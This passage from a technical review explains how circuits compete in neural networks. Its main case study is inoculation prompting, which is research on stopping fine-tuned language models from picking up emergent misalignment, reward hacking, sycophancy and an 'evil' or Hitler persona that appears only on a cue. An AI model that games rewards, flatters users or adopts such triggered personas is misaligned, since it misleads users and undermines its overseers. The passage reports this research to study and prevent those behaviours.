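where $f_r$ is the share of rare symbols, which the network can't memorise, and $f_v$ is the share of common symbols that appear with an unusual partner. If both are 10%, the induction circuit receives 19% of the gradient it would otherwise have had. This is gradient starvation, and it delayed the induction head without taking any capacity from it.

With more heads per layer, several induction heads can coexist. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked the heads of two-layer transformers during training on ordinary text and code. They estimated how sensitive the loss was to small changes in each head's weights. The heads started out alike and gradually separated into types, and two became induction heads. These two looked nearly identical on the full mixture of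 training text, but the loss on code was more sensitive to one of them. Removing that head mostly harmed predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. The two heads had partly specialized, and neither had displaced the other.

### A rival that helps

Two strategies can compete in one layer and cooperate in another. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a study of why in-context learning sometimes appears during training and later fades.

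Two-layer transformers were trained on images of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each sequence showed two characters with their labels and then a third character for the network to label, which always belonged to the same class as one of the first two. Each class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label of the matching character in the sequence or learn which label goes with which class.

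Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in a test sequence to tell the strategies apart. A network that copies from the sequence gives the swapped label, and one that relies on learned associations gives the original. Early in training, the networks copied. The two strategies then coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and the balance shifted until the networks followed the learned associations.

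The final strategy still depended on the sequence. It used learned associations to pick the right label from those in the sequence, and it did little better than chance when the right label was missing. The researchers suspect that the network stores its thousands of associations in superposition, since it had only eight heads per layer and internal vectors of 64 numbers, but they describe their evidence as preliminary.

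The change was almost entirely in the first layer. Its heads switched from attending to the previous position, as the first step of an induction head requires, to attending to their own position. When the researchers combined first-layer weights from one point in training with second-layer weights from a later point, the network behaved as it had at the earlier point. The second layer's heads stayed largely the same and became part of the new strategy, so half of the induction circuit survived.

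The shared second layer also explains why copying appeared. When labels changed from sequence to sequence, so that only copying could work, the networks got stuck for a long time. They learned quickly when given a second layer from a network that had finished training on the original data. A second layer from a network for which copying had never been useful also helped, if it was taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that network's training. Later ones did not help, probably because they had become too specialised. Once the association strategy had fully formed, further training on the original data no longer produced copying.

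Singh and colleagues summarise these interactions in a small mathematical model with the loss

$$\begin{aligned}
L ={}& \left(\lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\right)\,\lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2\\
&+\alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2.
\end{aligned}$$

The letters $a$ to $d$ are vectors that the model learns, the starred versions are their correct values, and $\otimes$ forms all products of the vectors' entries. Copying needs $a$, $b$ and $c$, while the association strategy needs $d$, $b$ and $c$, so progress on $b$ and $c$ helps both. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$. Copying develops faster because $a$ has fewer entries than $d$, but it leaves some loss if $\mu$ is above zero. In simulations, $a$ is nearly learned and then returns to zero as $d$ grows.

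The model assumes the competition term. With eight heads in the first layer, the transformer might have kept some for each strategy, and the model doesn't explain why it didn't. But the model correctly predicted that copying, the faster strategy, would last if it were as accurate as the alternative ($\mu = 0$). Singh and colleagues made copying easier by showing the network exactly the same image in the sequence and in the question, instead of two different drawings of the same character. Copying then persisted in the small networks. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer, although there the original data had caused only a partial decline by the end of training.

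Weight decay may favour the opposite outcome from the one in these small networks. Varma and colleagues mention earlier work by Singh's group in which in-context learning remained strong with weight decay but gave way to learned associations without it. They suggest circuit efficiency as the reason, since an induction head applies one general rule instead of storing thousands of associations.

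## Supplying a behaviour during training so that it is not learned

In the experiments so far, circuits competed for the gradient with other circuits in the same network. An instruction added to the prompt can take the place of a rival circuit. If the prompt already makes a language model behave as its training data demand, the residual is small, and the gradient does little to make the behaviour a general habit. Researchers can then remove the prompt and test what the model learned. In 2025, two teams independently developed this into a method intended to prevent models from learning bad habits, and both call it inoculation prompting.

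### The data, the instruction and the test

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated the method on a pair of habits. They rewrote the answers to a set of school mathematics problems in Spanish, all in capital letters. After they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these answers, it used both Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation too. To teach it only the capitals, they used the same examples but added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to each one. When they tested the model on unrelated requests without the prompt, it almost never answered in Spanish and still often wrote in capitals, though less reliably than after training without the prompt.

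Tan and colleagues applied this method to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned models on three datasets that cause this, using the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training. Without the prompt, the models almost never gave misaligned answers, but they still wrote insecure code.

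The comparison runs used the same data with no prompt or a different one. A placebo prompt closely resembled an effective prompt but left out the statement that the code often contains errors. Neither this placebo nor a meaningless string of symbols prevented misalignment, so in this test, changing the prompt between training and testing was not enough.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the idea on four kinds of flawed training data.

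| Flaw in the training data | What the added instruction said | Result without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Code that works only on the visible test case | Write code that passes only that test | With two of four prompts, more correct solutions than before training |
| Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance always have high ratings | Reviews about ambiance have higher ratings | Best prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy |
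| The model always agrees with the user's solution, which is always right | Behave as if the user is right | With most prompts, less agreement with wrong solutions |
| Persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit | Write a mean reply | With four of five prompts, less abuse than with a safety instruction added only at the test |

Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, worked much less well. Changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" also made one prompt far less effective for the mathematics data.

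The method can only prevent learning, so it can't teach a model anything that isn't in the data. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* repeated the mathematics test in a version designed to rule out shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake.

### How much is left to learn

Wichers and colleagues sketch a formula for the size of the effect. Let $T_0$ be the strength of a trait in the original model, $T_s$ its strength when the same model receives the prompt, and $T^*$ its strength in the training data. After training with the prompt and testing without it, the trait should have the strength

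$$T_{\text{after}} = T_0 + k\,(T^* - T_s).$$

The bracket is the residual, the part of the trait that the prompt doesn't supply, and $k$ is the share of the learning that carries over to conversations without the prompt. Suppose the trait scores 10 in the original model, 70 with the prompt and 90 in the data. With $k = 1$, inoculated training raises it to 30, whereas ordinary training raises it to 90. If the score with the prompt is 95 instead of 70, inoculated training lowers the trait to 5.

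The formula predicts that the prompts that most strongly elicit a trait before training will prevent the most learning. Wichers and colleagues found positive correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the prompts made the original model write a hard-coded answer, but several still worked well as inoculation. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that prompts against emergent misalignment often fail to elicit it before training. A prompt may make bad answers more likely without producing any in a sample, but these cases don't fit the simplest version of the residual account.

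The formula also explains some side effects. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on empathetic and playful answers, with a prompt that asked for playfulness. The model learned neither trait, probably because playful answers also tend to be empathetic, so the prompt supplied both. When the answers were playful and brief and the prompt asked for brevity, the model learned to be playful but stayed about as wordy as before.

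In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. Adding "You are Bob" to the prompt during further training then limited the learning of Spanish about as well as the direct instruction to speak Spanish did. A similar prompt based on a character who writes in capitals worked less well. "You are Bob" contains no reference to Spanish, so its effect on Spanish depends on what it leads the model to expect.

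*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) measured the error directly by calculating the loss of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers written in an "evil" persona, which the model had not been trained on. The average loss per token was 3.70 without a prompt, 3.36 with prompts that asked for evil answers and 3.83 with neutral prompts. Asking for evil answers reduced the loss by only about 9%, but the average includes the many tokens that have nothing to do with the persona.

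The residual account also predicts that bad examples without the prompt will still teach the trait, because nothing supplies it and the full error remains. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) simulated a filter that misses some of the bad answers, leaving them without an inoculation prompt. The trait appeared more in normal conversation at every error rate tested.

### Learning a behaviour on cue

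The main rival explanation is that the model does learn the behaviour but shows it only when cued by a prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*.

A toy calculation shows how the two explanations relate. Let the target be 1 and the output be $s + a + w$, where $s$ is what the prompt supplies before training, $a$ is a weight that counts only when the prompt is present, and $w$ is a weight that always counts. Both weights start at 0 and learn at the same rate. Training without a prompt would raise $w$ to 1. The table gives the final value of $w$, which is the strength of the trait at the test.

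| Prompt in training | Same prompt in every example | Ten prompts used equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant ($s = 0$) | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Supplies most of the trait ($s = 0.8$) | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Even an irrelevant prompt halves the trait, because the cue weight $a$ absorbs half of the residual. With ten irrelevant prompts, each prompt has its own cue weight, which gets a gradient from only a tenth of the examples, so $w$ learns nearly all of the trait. A prompt that supplies the trait still protects the model when its wording varies. The two explanations also predict different initial gradients on $w$, which are 1 with the irrelevant prompt and 0.2 with the prompt that supplies the trait.

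Learning a behaviour on cue, as a response to the prompt, is itself a form of competition during training, because the weight tied to the prompt takes part of the gradient. This lowers $k$ in Wichers and colleagues' formula. In the toy calculation with a single prompt, $k$ is 0.5. Wichers and colleagues also estimated $k$ for GPT-4.1 mini on eight traits. It was usually close to 1, so that model learned little on cue.

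Experiments with irrelevant prompts have given mixed results. Riché and Warncke replicated seven set-ups from the two 2025 papers and also trained Qwen models with fixed sentences, such as a fact about Venus. In most of the set-ups, training with these sentences left some traits weaker once the sentences were removed, and a few of the sentences worked as well as real inoculation prompts. But in the set-up with Spanish and capitals, they made the traits generalise better. Grant and colleagues found almost no effect. Models trained with neutral instructions kept 95% of the evil persona's strength, and models trained with random sentences kept 97%.

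Experiments that vary the prompt's wording give stronger evidence for learning on cue. In Riché and Warncke's replications with insecure code and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task), replacing the fixed prompt with many rephrasings removed most or all of the protection against misalignment. Grant and colleagues trained models on sycophantic answers. Without a defence, the sycophancy score was 94.1. Training with a single prompt reduced it to 5.6 on average, but choosing at random among three prompts reduced it only to 41.1. The toy calculation predicts a much smaller difference, from 0.10 to 0.15.

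Rephrasing is an imperfect test. Riché and Warncke note that it could also slow down genuine inoculation, and each point in their plots comes from a single training run. They think a prompt that already evokes the bad trait helps the model quickly tie the trait to that prompt, which removes the need to learn it in general. This may happen because a route that starts out stronger also learns faster, as in the earlier calculations for circuits with several layers. Riché and Warncke conclude that when the method works well, most of its effect is specific to the unwanted trait.

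They also warn about prompts that request everything in the data. Such a prompt leaves no error, so the model learns neither the unwanted trait nor the wanted one. Researchers who measured only the unwanted trait would count this as a success.

### Bringing the behaviour back

Because the prompt is absent at the test, inference competition between it and a bad circuit can't explain why an inoculated model behaves better than one trained on the same data without the prompt. The two models' weights must differ. But the inoculated model may still have a circuit for the behaviour. The circuit might need a cue, or it might be active but too weak to overcome the model's usual tendencies.

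Restoring the prompt after training helps to test whether the weights learned to produce the behaviour when prompted. If they did, the trained model should respond to the prompt more strongly than the original model did, and perhaps also to similar prompts that had no effect before. If the prompt supplied the behaviour and the weights learned nothing, the two models should respond to it in much the same way.

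In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt about a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, the model gave misaligned answers even with harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

They also used a dataset that teaches a model to adopt Adolf Hitler's persona when a question has a particular format. Models trained without inoculation gave Hitler as their name in 31% of answers to such questions. Of ten models trained with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven did so in at most 1% of answers without the prompt. When the researchers restored it, the rate was close to 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back. For models trained with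 a different inoculation prompt, only prompts very similar to that one brought it back.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) likewise found that a negated prompt often still elicits bad behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back most of a behaviour when they put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. This would be expected if the model had learned the behaviour on cue, though the evidence is correlational.

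But one replication suggests that cues aren't the whole explanation. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested three models with 6.9 billion weights each. Inoculation reduced their rates of misaligned answers from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%, and it worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the test included the prompt. If the models had learned the behaviour fully and only tied it to the prompt, restoring the prompt should have removed all of it.

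### Supplying a direction instead of words

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed a related method, preventative steering, in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. To find the one for evil, researchers average the activity over many evil answers and subtract the average over answers that are not evil. During fine-tuning they add this vector to the activity $h$ at one layer,

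$$\tilde h = h + \epsilon v,$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the strength, and they remove it afterwards. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the idea, the model then no longer needs to shift in that direction to fit the data.

Grant and colleagues compared this method with inoculation prompting on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training on strongly evil answers gave an evil score of 91.7 out of 100. Adding a vector of strength 2 during training lowered the score to 33.3, and using a random choice among three inoculation prompts lowered it to 31.6. A random vector of the same length and a vector for sycophancy each gave almost no protection.

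If the vector worked only by supplying what the data demand, it should reduce the loss. At low strengths it did, and the loss was lowest at 0.75. At a strength of 2, though, the loss was 3.97, higher than the 3.70 without a vector. Protection kept improving, with evil scores of 63.3 at a strength of 1 and 2.8 at a strength of 9. The loss changes with the strength of the vector according to

$$\frac{dL}{d\epsilon} = \sum_t \langle \nabla_{h_t} L,\, v\rangle,$$

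where the sum runs over all positions in the text. Below the minimum, more activity along the vector would reduce the loss, so training pushes the network towards the trait. Above the minimum, the vector supplies more of the trait than the data call for, and training pushes against it. In the toy calculation without a cue weight, a source that supplied 1.5 when the target was 1 would drive $w$ to −0.5.

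The trained networks fit this account. Compared with the original model, the model's own activity along the evil direction was 7.0 units lower after training with steering, 5.7 units higher after ordinary training, and 2.2 units higher after inoculation. Steering could also weaken a trait the model already had. When a model trained on strongly evil answers was trained further on such answers, steering left its score 61 points lower than ordinary training did, whereas inoculation with three prompts made a difference of less than one point.

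In a comment on the post *Inoculation prompting*, a member of Wichers and colleagues' project gives a similar explanation of why prompts work. The team first expected the method to work by making the bad behaviour count as obedience. The commenter came to think it works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training doesn't strengthen the model's tendency to hack rewards.

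Grant and colleagues also changed the gradient directly, without adding a vector to the activity. When they forced the gradient's component along the evil vector to point away from the trait, the evil score after one pass through the data was 0.5 instead of 90.0. When they only removed this component, the score was still 89.6. The network evidently learned the trait through other directions, so a small gradient along one direction is not enough to prevent learning. Inoculation prompts reduced this component nearly to zero, but removing the rest of it did not change how well they protected against the trait. If the prompts work through a smaller residual, the relevant part of the gradient must lie outside this component.

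### When the model generates its own training data

In reinforcement learning, a prompt can affect both which answers the model samples and how much it learns from them. Wichers and colleagues describe a method called recontextualisation, which some of them developed with Ariana Azarbal in 2025. It separates the two effects by having the model generate responses under one prompt and then training it on them under another. Suppose the model samples a bad token that has a probability of 10% under the ordinary prompt and receives an advantage of 1. Training under the ordinary prompt raises the token's logit by 0.9 times the learning rate. If a prompt that requests the bad behaviour gives the token a probability of 80%, training under that prompt raises the logit by only 0.2 times the learning rate. The experiment with honest answers described earlier did the reverse, sampling answers with a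 prompt that encouraged cheating and then training on them without it.

A November 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, used inoculation prompts in Anthropic's own reinforcement learning to present reward hacking as acceptable. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this substantially reduced emergent misalignment. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning with a hint about a loophole exploited it almost every time when given the hint and almost never without it. The paper concludes that the behaviour depends on the prompt, but the same pattern could appear if the hint alone had caused the hacking from the beginning. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how often the original model hacked with the same hint.

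Dubiński and colleagues tested whether it matters if a model trains on its own answers or another model's. They prompted GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods, removed every response containing a word that began with "a" so that there would be something to learn, and fine-tuned the model on the rest with the same prompt. When they used the prompt again at test time, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The figure was 21.6% when GPT-4.1 had instead trained on falsehoods written by Qwen3-32B. DeepSeek-V3.1 was also less misaligned after training on its own answers than on another model's, but Qwen3-32B was not.

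In a further test with DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, misalignment on cue increased as the training answers became less probable under the model. The residual account can explain this. The prompt already makes the model's own answers likely, so little error remains to learn from. Another model's answers leave a larger error, and some of what the model learns from that error can become tied to the prompt.

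## How circuits compete when the trained network acts

Once a network's weights are fixed, its circuits can't strengthen or weaken one another in any lasting way. But there are several ways one circuit can still change what another contributes to a particular output, or whether that contribution makes a difference.

### Adding up logits

Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B. One circuit adds 2 to A's logit and another adds 1.5 to B's. The softmax function then gives A the probability

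$$p_A = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1.5}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.62.$$

If a researcher removes the second circuit, B's logit falls to 0 and the probability of A rises to about 0.88. This happens without any training or any change to the first circuit's weights. Restoring the second circuit brings the probability back to 0.62.

The first circuit adds 2 to A's logit whether or not the second is active. The two conflict only because the probabilities must sum to one and the agent can take only one action. A third circuit that added 3 to both logits would not affect the choice.

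Adding the circuits' logits has the same effect as multiplying their probabilities for each action and rescaling the results to sum to 1. By itself, the first circuit would give A a probability of 0.88, and the second would give it 0.18. Multiplying and rescaling gives 0.62 again. A single circuit can therefore almost rule out an action by giving it a very low probability, even if another circuit gives it a high one. If the network averaged the probabilities instead, A would get 0.53, and a single circuit could not almost rule out an action in this way.

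### Attention, inhibition and gates

Circuits can interfere with each other more directly inside the network. For example, if two positions have equal scores in an attention head, each gets half of the attention. If a circuit raises the first position's score by 2, the second position's share drops to 12%, so the head passes on less than a quarter as much information from it as before. A circuit that relies on the second position then loses part of its input, even though that position's score hasn't changed.

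Inhibition occurs when one unit's activity lowers another's through a negative weight. Suppose a rectified linear unit that favours B receives an input of 1.5, but a unit in an earlier layer that favours A subtracts its activity of 2. The total is −0.5, so the unit that favours B outputs zero and B gets no support.

A gate multiplies a circuit's output by a number, often between 0 and 1, that another part of the network computes. In the kinetic competition described earlier, a gate divided a prediction between two subcircuits. A gate can also depend on the context alone, and can then silence a circuit for B without itself favouring A.

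The table gives the probability of A in a toy calculation with the same two circuits.

| How the circuits interact | Both present | Circuit for B removed | Circuit for A removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their logits add up | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| The circuit for A inhibits the circuit for B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| The context closes a gate on the circuit for B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

When the circuit for A inhibits the circuit for B, or a closed gate blocks it, removing the circuit for B has no effect. A researcher who tried only that might conclude that the network has no circuit for B. Removing the circuit for A reveals the circuit for B if it was inhibited, but a circuit blocked by a gate stays hidden until the context changes.

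### What a bid could be

Pope and Turner claim that shards bid for plans, but they don't say which of these mechanisms carries the bids. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope said that people's values affect both which plans come to mind and which plan they prefer once there are several to compare. For example, someone working out how to get their mother out of a burning building will think of firefighters, and probably won't think of an explosion that throws her clear. A shard could thus influence a decision by bringing up a plan or by affecting the comparison between plans. Pope also suggested that the comparison could change a plan while it is still forming.

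Lang gives a more specific reading in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*. An agent may face a situation that resembles several earlier ones and so activates several sets of computations. Each set runs to completion, largely without interference from the others, and produces high log-probabilities for the actions it favours. The last layer adds these log-probabilities and applies a softmax, as in the calculation with A and B. Lang wrote that he didn't know whether he agreed with this reading, and he recommended studying the insides of policy networks over further speculation.

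Lang's reading applies to single actions. A plan is a sequence of actions whose consequences the agent has to predict, so shards can bid for plans only if something produces those plans. The designer need not supply a separate module for this. *Searching for Goals* describes work from 2024 and 2025 on an agent trained without a built-in model of its environment. Researchers found that the agent searches internally, both forwards from its present situation and backwards from the goal. This is evidence that the agent learned to plan, but not that several shards bid for its plans.

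In Millidge's account, which is similar to Lang's, loosely connected circuits activate to the extent that the present state resembles states that led to reward. A softmax or something like it determines which one shapes behaviour. Millidge was unsure how the theory's coalitions of shards could form. He raised the possibility that the early parts of one circuit also activate another, so the two tend to be active together.

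He described two alternatives. In the first, the network resolves the conflict while interpreting its input. Different computations might produce different interpretations of the situation, but the network settles on one and then works out a single action to match. By the time it computes the logits, no circuit supports a second action. The second alternative is the one big circuit mentioned earlier, which has no separate competitors.

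Millidge found the evidence mixed. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, detectors for curves feed into detectors for fur, which feed into detectors for dogs, and each feature depends on many features in the layer below. In transformers, researchers had isolated more self-contained circuits, such as induction heads. Transformer layers add their results to a running total, and Millidge thought this might encourage separate circuits. He knew of almost no studies of reasonably large networks trained with policy gradients.

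### Action selection in the lamprey

A reader of Pope and Turner's essay compared the bidding it describes to the way a lamprey, a parasitic fish, selects its actions, as Stephan Guyenet describes in *The Hungry Brain*. Different regions of the lamprey's pallium, the part of the brain that evolved into our cerebral cortex, specialise in different behaviours, such as tracking prey or fleeing. Each region sends a signal to the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, and the signal is stronger when the behaviour looks more valuable. A nearby predator produces a strong signal for fleeing and a weak one for building a nest. The basal ganglia hold back all these behaviours by default and release the one with the strongest signal. The region that sent that signal then carries out the behaviour.

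The reader thought this made shard theory more likely to be broadly correct. It does show that a nervous system can select actions through something like bidding. But the lamprey has a dedicated selector with inhibition as its default state, and most artificial policy networks have only the arithmetic of the last layer. The rule is also different. With bids of 2 and 1.5, a selector that picks the strongest would choose A every time, while the softmax chooses it 62% of the time. (A developer can move the softmax towards the lamprey's rule by dividing the logits by a small number first. Dividing by 0.1 raises the probability of A to 99%.)

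Even in brains, this kind of competition may occur only in certain parts. Millidge notes that the human basal ganglia have separate pathways for exciting and inhibiting actions, which suggests some competition, but that they mostly select actions and leave other areas to carry them out. As far as he knew, the motor cortex doesn't have the same level of competition between behaviours. The comparison with brains makes bidding a reasonable hypothesis about artificial networks, but only experiments on those networks can test it.

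### Two goals in one maze

Turner's team carried out such an experiment in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). They studied a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five area of squares in the top right corner. When the team placed it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner.

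To find out what affected whether the network reached the cheese, the researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. A simple statistical model based on three distances predicted whether the network would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps between them. The network therefore seemed to respond to the straight-line distance to the cheese as well as the length of the path.

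These statistics show that the choice depends on context, as shard theory predicts, but a single tightly coupled circuit could also produce this dependence. The researchers therefore looked inside the network. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze's layout. In eleven of these channels, the highest activations marked the position of the cheese.

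The researchers then replaced the activity in the eleven channels with activity from a different maze. The most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels thus affect behaviour mainly by representing where the cheese is, though they seem to carry some other information.

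Editing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the network to a different part of the maze. Squares near the route to the top right corner were easier targets than squares far from it, as one would expect if a pull towards the corner remained active. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better than editing one. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

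In a further test, the researchers subtracted the network's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. They also made a vector for the top right corner by comparing mazes whose highest reachable points were at different heights. They then added or subtracted these vectors while the network ran.

| Intervention | Effect at decision squares |
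|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to head for the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No effect on heading for the cheese |
| Add the corner vector | More likely to head for the corner |
| Subtract the corner vector | No less likely to head for the corner |
| Add the corner vector and subtract the cheese vector | Both effects at once |

The last row supports the view that the two influences are at least partly separable. This result surprised Mini and colleagues, who had expected the vectors to disrupt each other. The middle rows are harder to reconcile with simple bids. If the cheese vector were the strength of a bid, adding it should make the network more likely to go to the cheese, just as subtracting it makes the network less likely to.

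A possible explanation is that the rest of the network uses the vector to detect whether there is cheese and where, so removing this information changes the network's behavior but adding it a second time doesn't. The researchers report that subtracting the vector often had the same effect as keeping the network from detecting the cheese. One reader of their earlier posts similarly objected to calling such a channel part of the network's motivation, because it might only encode where the cheese is. A network with incorrect information about the cheese would also go to the wrong place. The interventions show that the channels affect the network's behavior, but they don't show where the network weighs the cheese against the corner. The researchers also didn't isolate the circuits that produce the pull towards the corner, so only one of the two competitors has been partly located.

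### Several targets in the same channels

A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, summarised in *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, extended this work to a game with more targets. The agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, and open the matching locks to reach a gem. The network was smaller, with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen.

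In this network, the researchers found that largely the same channels responded to each target, rather than a separate set for each. They placed each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor. As the agent approached, the channels responded in largely the same way to each object, and only the level of activity differed. In two of the layers, the average correlations between the responses to different objects were 0.96 and 0.93.

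The level of activity also affected which object the agent pursued. In a maze with an object in each of four arms and no locks, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went for the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time. Such large shifts put the network in states it would never reach by itself, so they don't prove that it normally chooses this way.

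Better evidence comes from what the researchers call spatial gating. Strongly negative activations marked the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit, and they rose towards zero as it collected each object. When the researchers set the activations in three arms to zero, which is within their normal range, the agent went to the remaining arm in every test, although the others were open. In another test, the agent avoided the arms set to zero regardless of which objects were in them.

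The order of processing resembles Millidge's first alternative. The current target could be read from the third layer with 99% accuracy. The direction of movement was easiest to read later, in the second layer after the convolutional ones, with 67% accuracy. The network apparently selects a target first and then computes how to reach it. Training may have favoured this arrangement, because the order of the keys never varied and the agent never had to weigh one against another. The thesis also examined only one small network, mostly at a single point in training. Still, a researcher who assumed that each goal had its own circuit would have misunderstood how this agent chooses.

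### A recalled fact against the prompt

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) set up a conflict between copying and recall in language models. They used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where the model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from its training. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, the copied word won in 96% of 10,000 prompts.

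Transformers suit this kind of analysis because each layer adds its results to a running total, the residual stream:

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}.$$

Here $a^l$ is the sum of what the attention heads in layer $l$ contribute, and $m^l$ is the contribution of the layer's other main part, a small feed-forward network. The last step turns the total into logits. Researchers can apply that step to a single component's contribution to see how much it adds to the logit for "Google" or "Apple". This method can mislead, especially in early layers, so researchers need to check its results by changing the components themselves.

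Attention heads contributed more to the outcome than the feed-forward parts, and a few heads accounted for most of the effect. Several heads in the second half of the network promoted the copied word. Two others, one in each of the last two layers, produced about 70% of the total effect against it. These two heads attended to the same word in the prompt as the copying heads but lowered its logit, and they did little to raise the logit of the true answer. Ortu and colleagues note that McDougall and colleagues had identified both heads in 2023 as suppressing copying in GPT-2 small.

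When Ortu and colleagues removed both suppressor heads, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they multiplied the heads' attention to the copied word by five, the share rose from 4% to 50%. Doing the same to three heads in Pythia-6.9B, a larger model, raised it from 30% to 50%. They changed the attention after the softmax, which left the heads' attention to other words the same, so the gain came from stronger suppression of the copied word.

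Suppressing the copied word leads the model to the true answer only if that answer is already the next most likely. Lowering one word's logit raises the probabilities of all other words by the same factor, whether they are true or not. In a replication, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", and kept 4,329 prompts for which GPT-2 small gave either the true answer or the one in the prompt. Strengthening the suppressor heads reduced the number of copied answers from 2,171 to 175, but the number of true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. About 1,400 answers were now neither true nor copied.

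The question format had as large an effect as the intervention on the heads. With the original repeated sentence, GPT-2 small gave the true answer to 5% of the prompts, and strengthening the suppressor heads raised this to 46%. With a question, it gave the true answer to about half of them without any intervention. In the repeated-sentence format, replacing the first word, "Redefine", with "Review" lowered the share of true answers to 1.9%, while "Assess" raised it to 6.4%. How strongly each circuit affects the answer therefore depends on details of the input that have little to do with the facts the model has learned.

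Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed the main results for GPT-2 small and Pythia after correcting the data. The original dataset should have contained only prompts that the model would otherwise complete with the true answer, but GPT-2 small did so for only 5,179 of the 10,000. The questions were also largely about cars and computers, where the product name often contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator". The strengthened heads made true answers the more common outcome in only three subject categories, including cars and computers.

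Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, showed no comparable pair of decisive heads. Disabling the head that most favoured the copied word, or strengthening the two that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the conflict is spread over many components, or the method fails to find the ones that matter. So we can't assume that a few heads settle such conflicts in today's much larger models.

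These experiments are also about facts, whereas shard theory is about values. A user who tries to talk a model out of a refusal may create a similar conflict between what the model learned and what the prompt says. But Dotsinski and colleagues are wary of extending their results to such cases, because the models they tested had not been trained to hold conversations or to treat a user's claims differently from text the models wrote themselves.

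### Conflict in written reasoning

Many current language models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the March 2026 forum post *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, the poster asked whether this text makes it possible to reassess shard theory. One respondent thought the theory describes fairly well how current language models make decisions, but expected more intelligent and reflective systems to maximise some goal that had won out over the others. The poster had a related doubt, that a shard capable of planning would eventually take control. Neither of them supported their prediction with an experiment.

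A chain of thought changes how circuits compete during inference. In a single forward pass, the circuits' contributions add up once. When a model reasons in writing, each word it samples becomes part of the input for everything that follows. An early choice can therefore change which circuits are active later, although the weights stay fixed.

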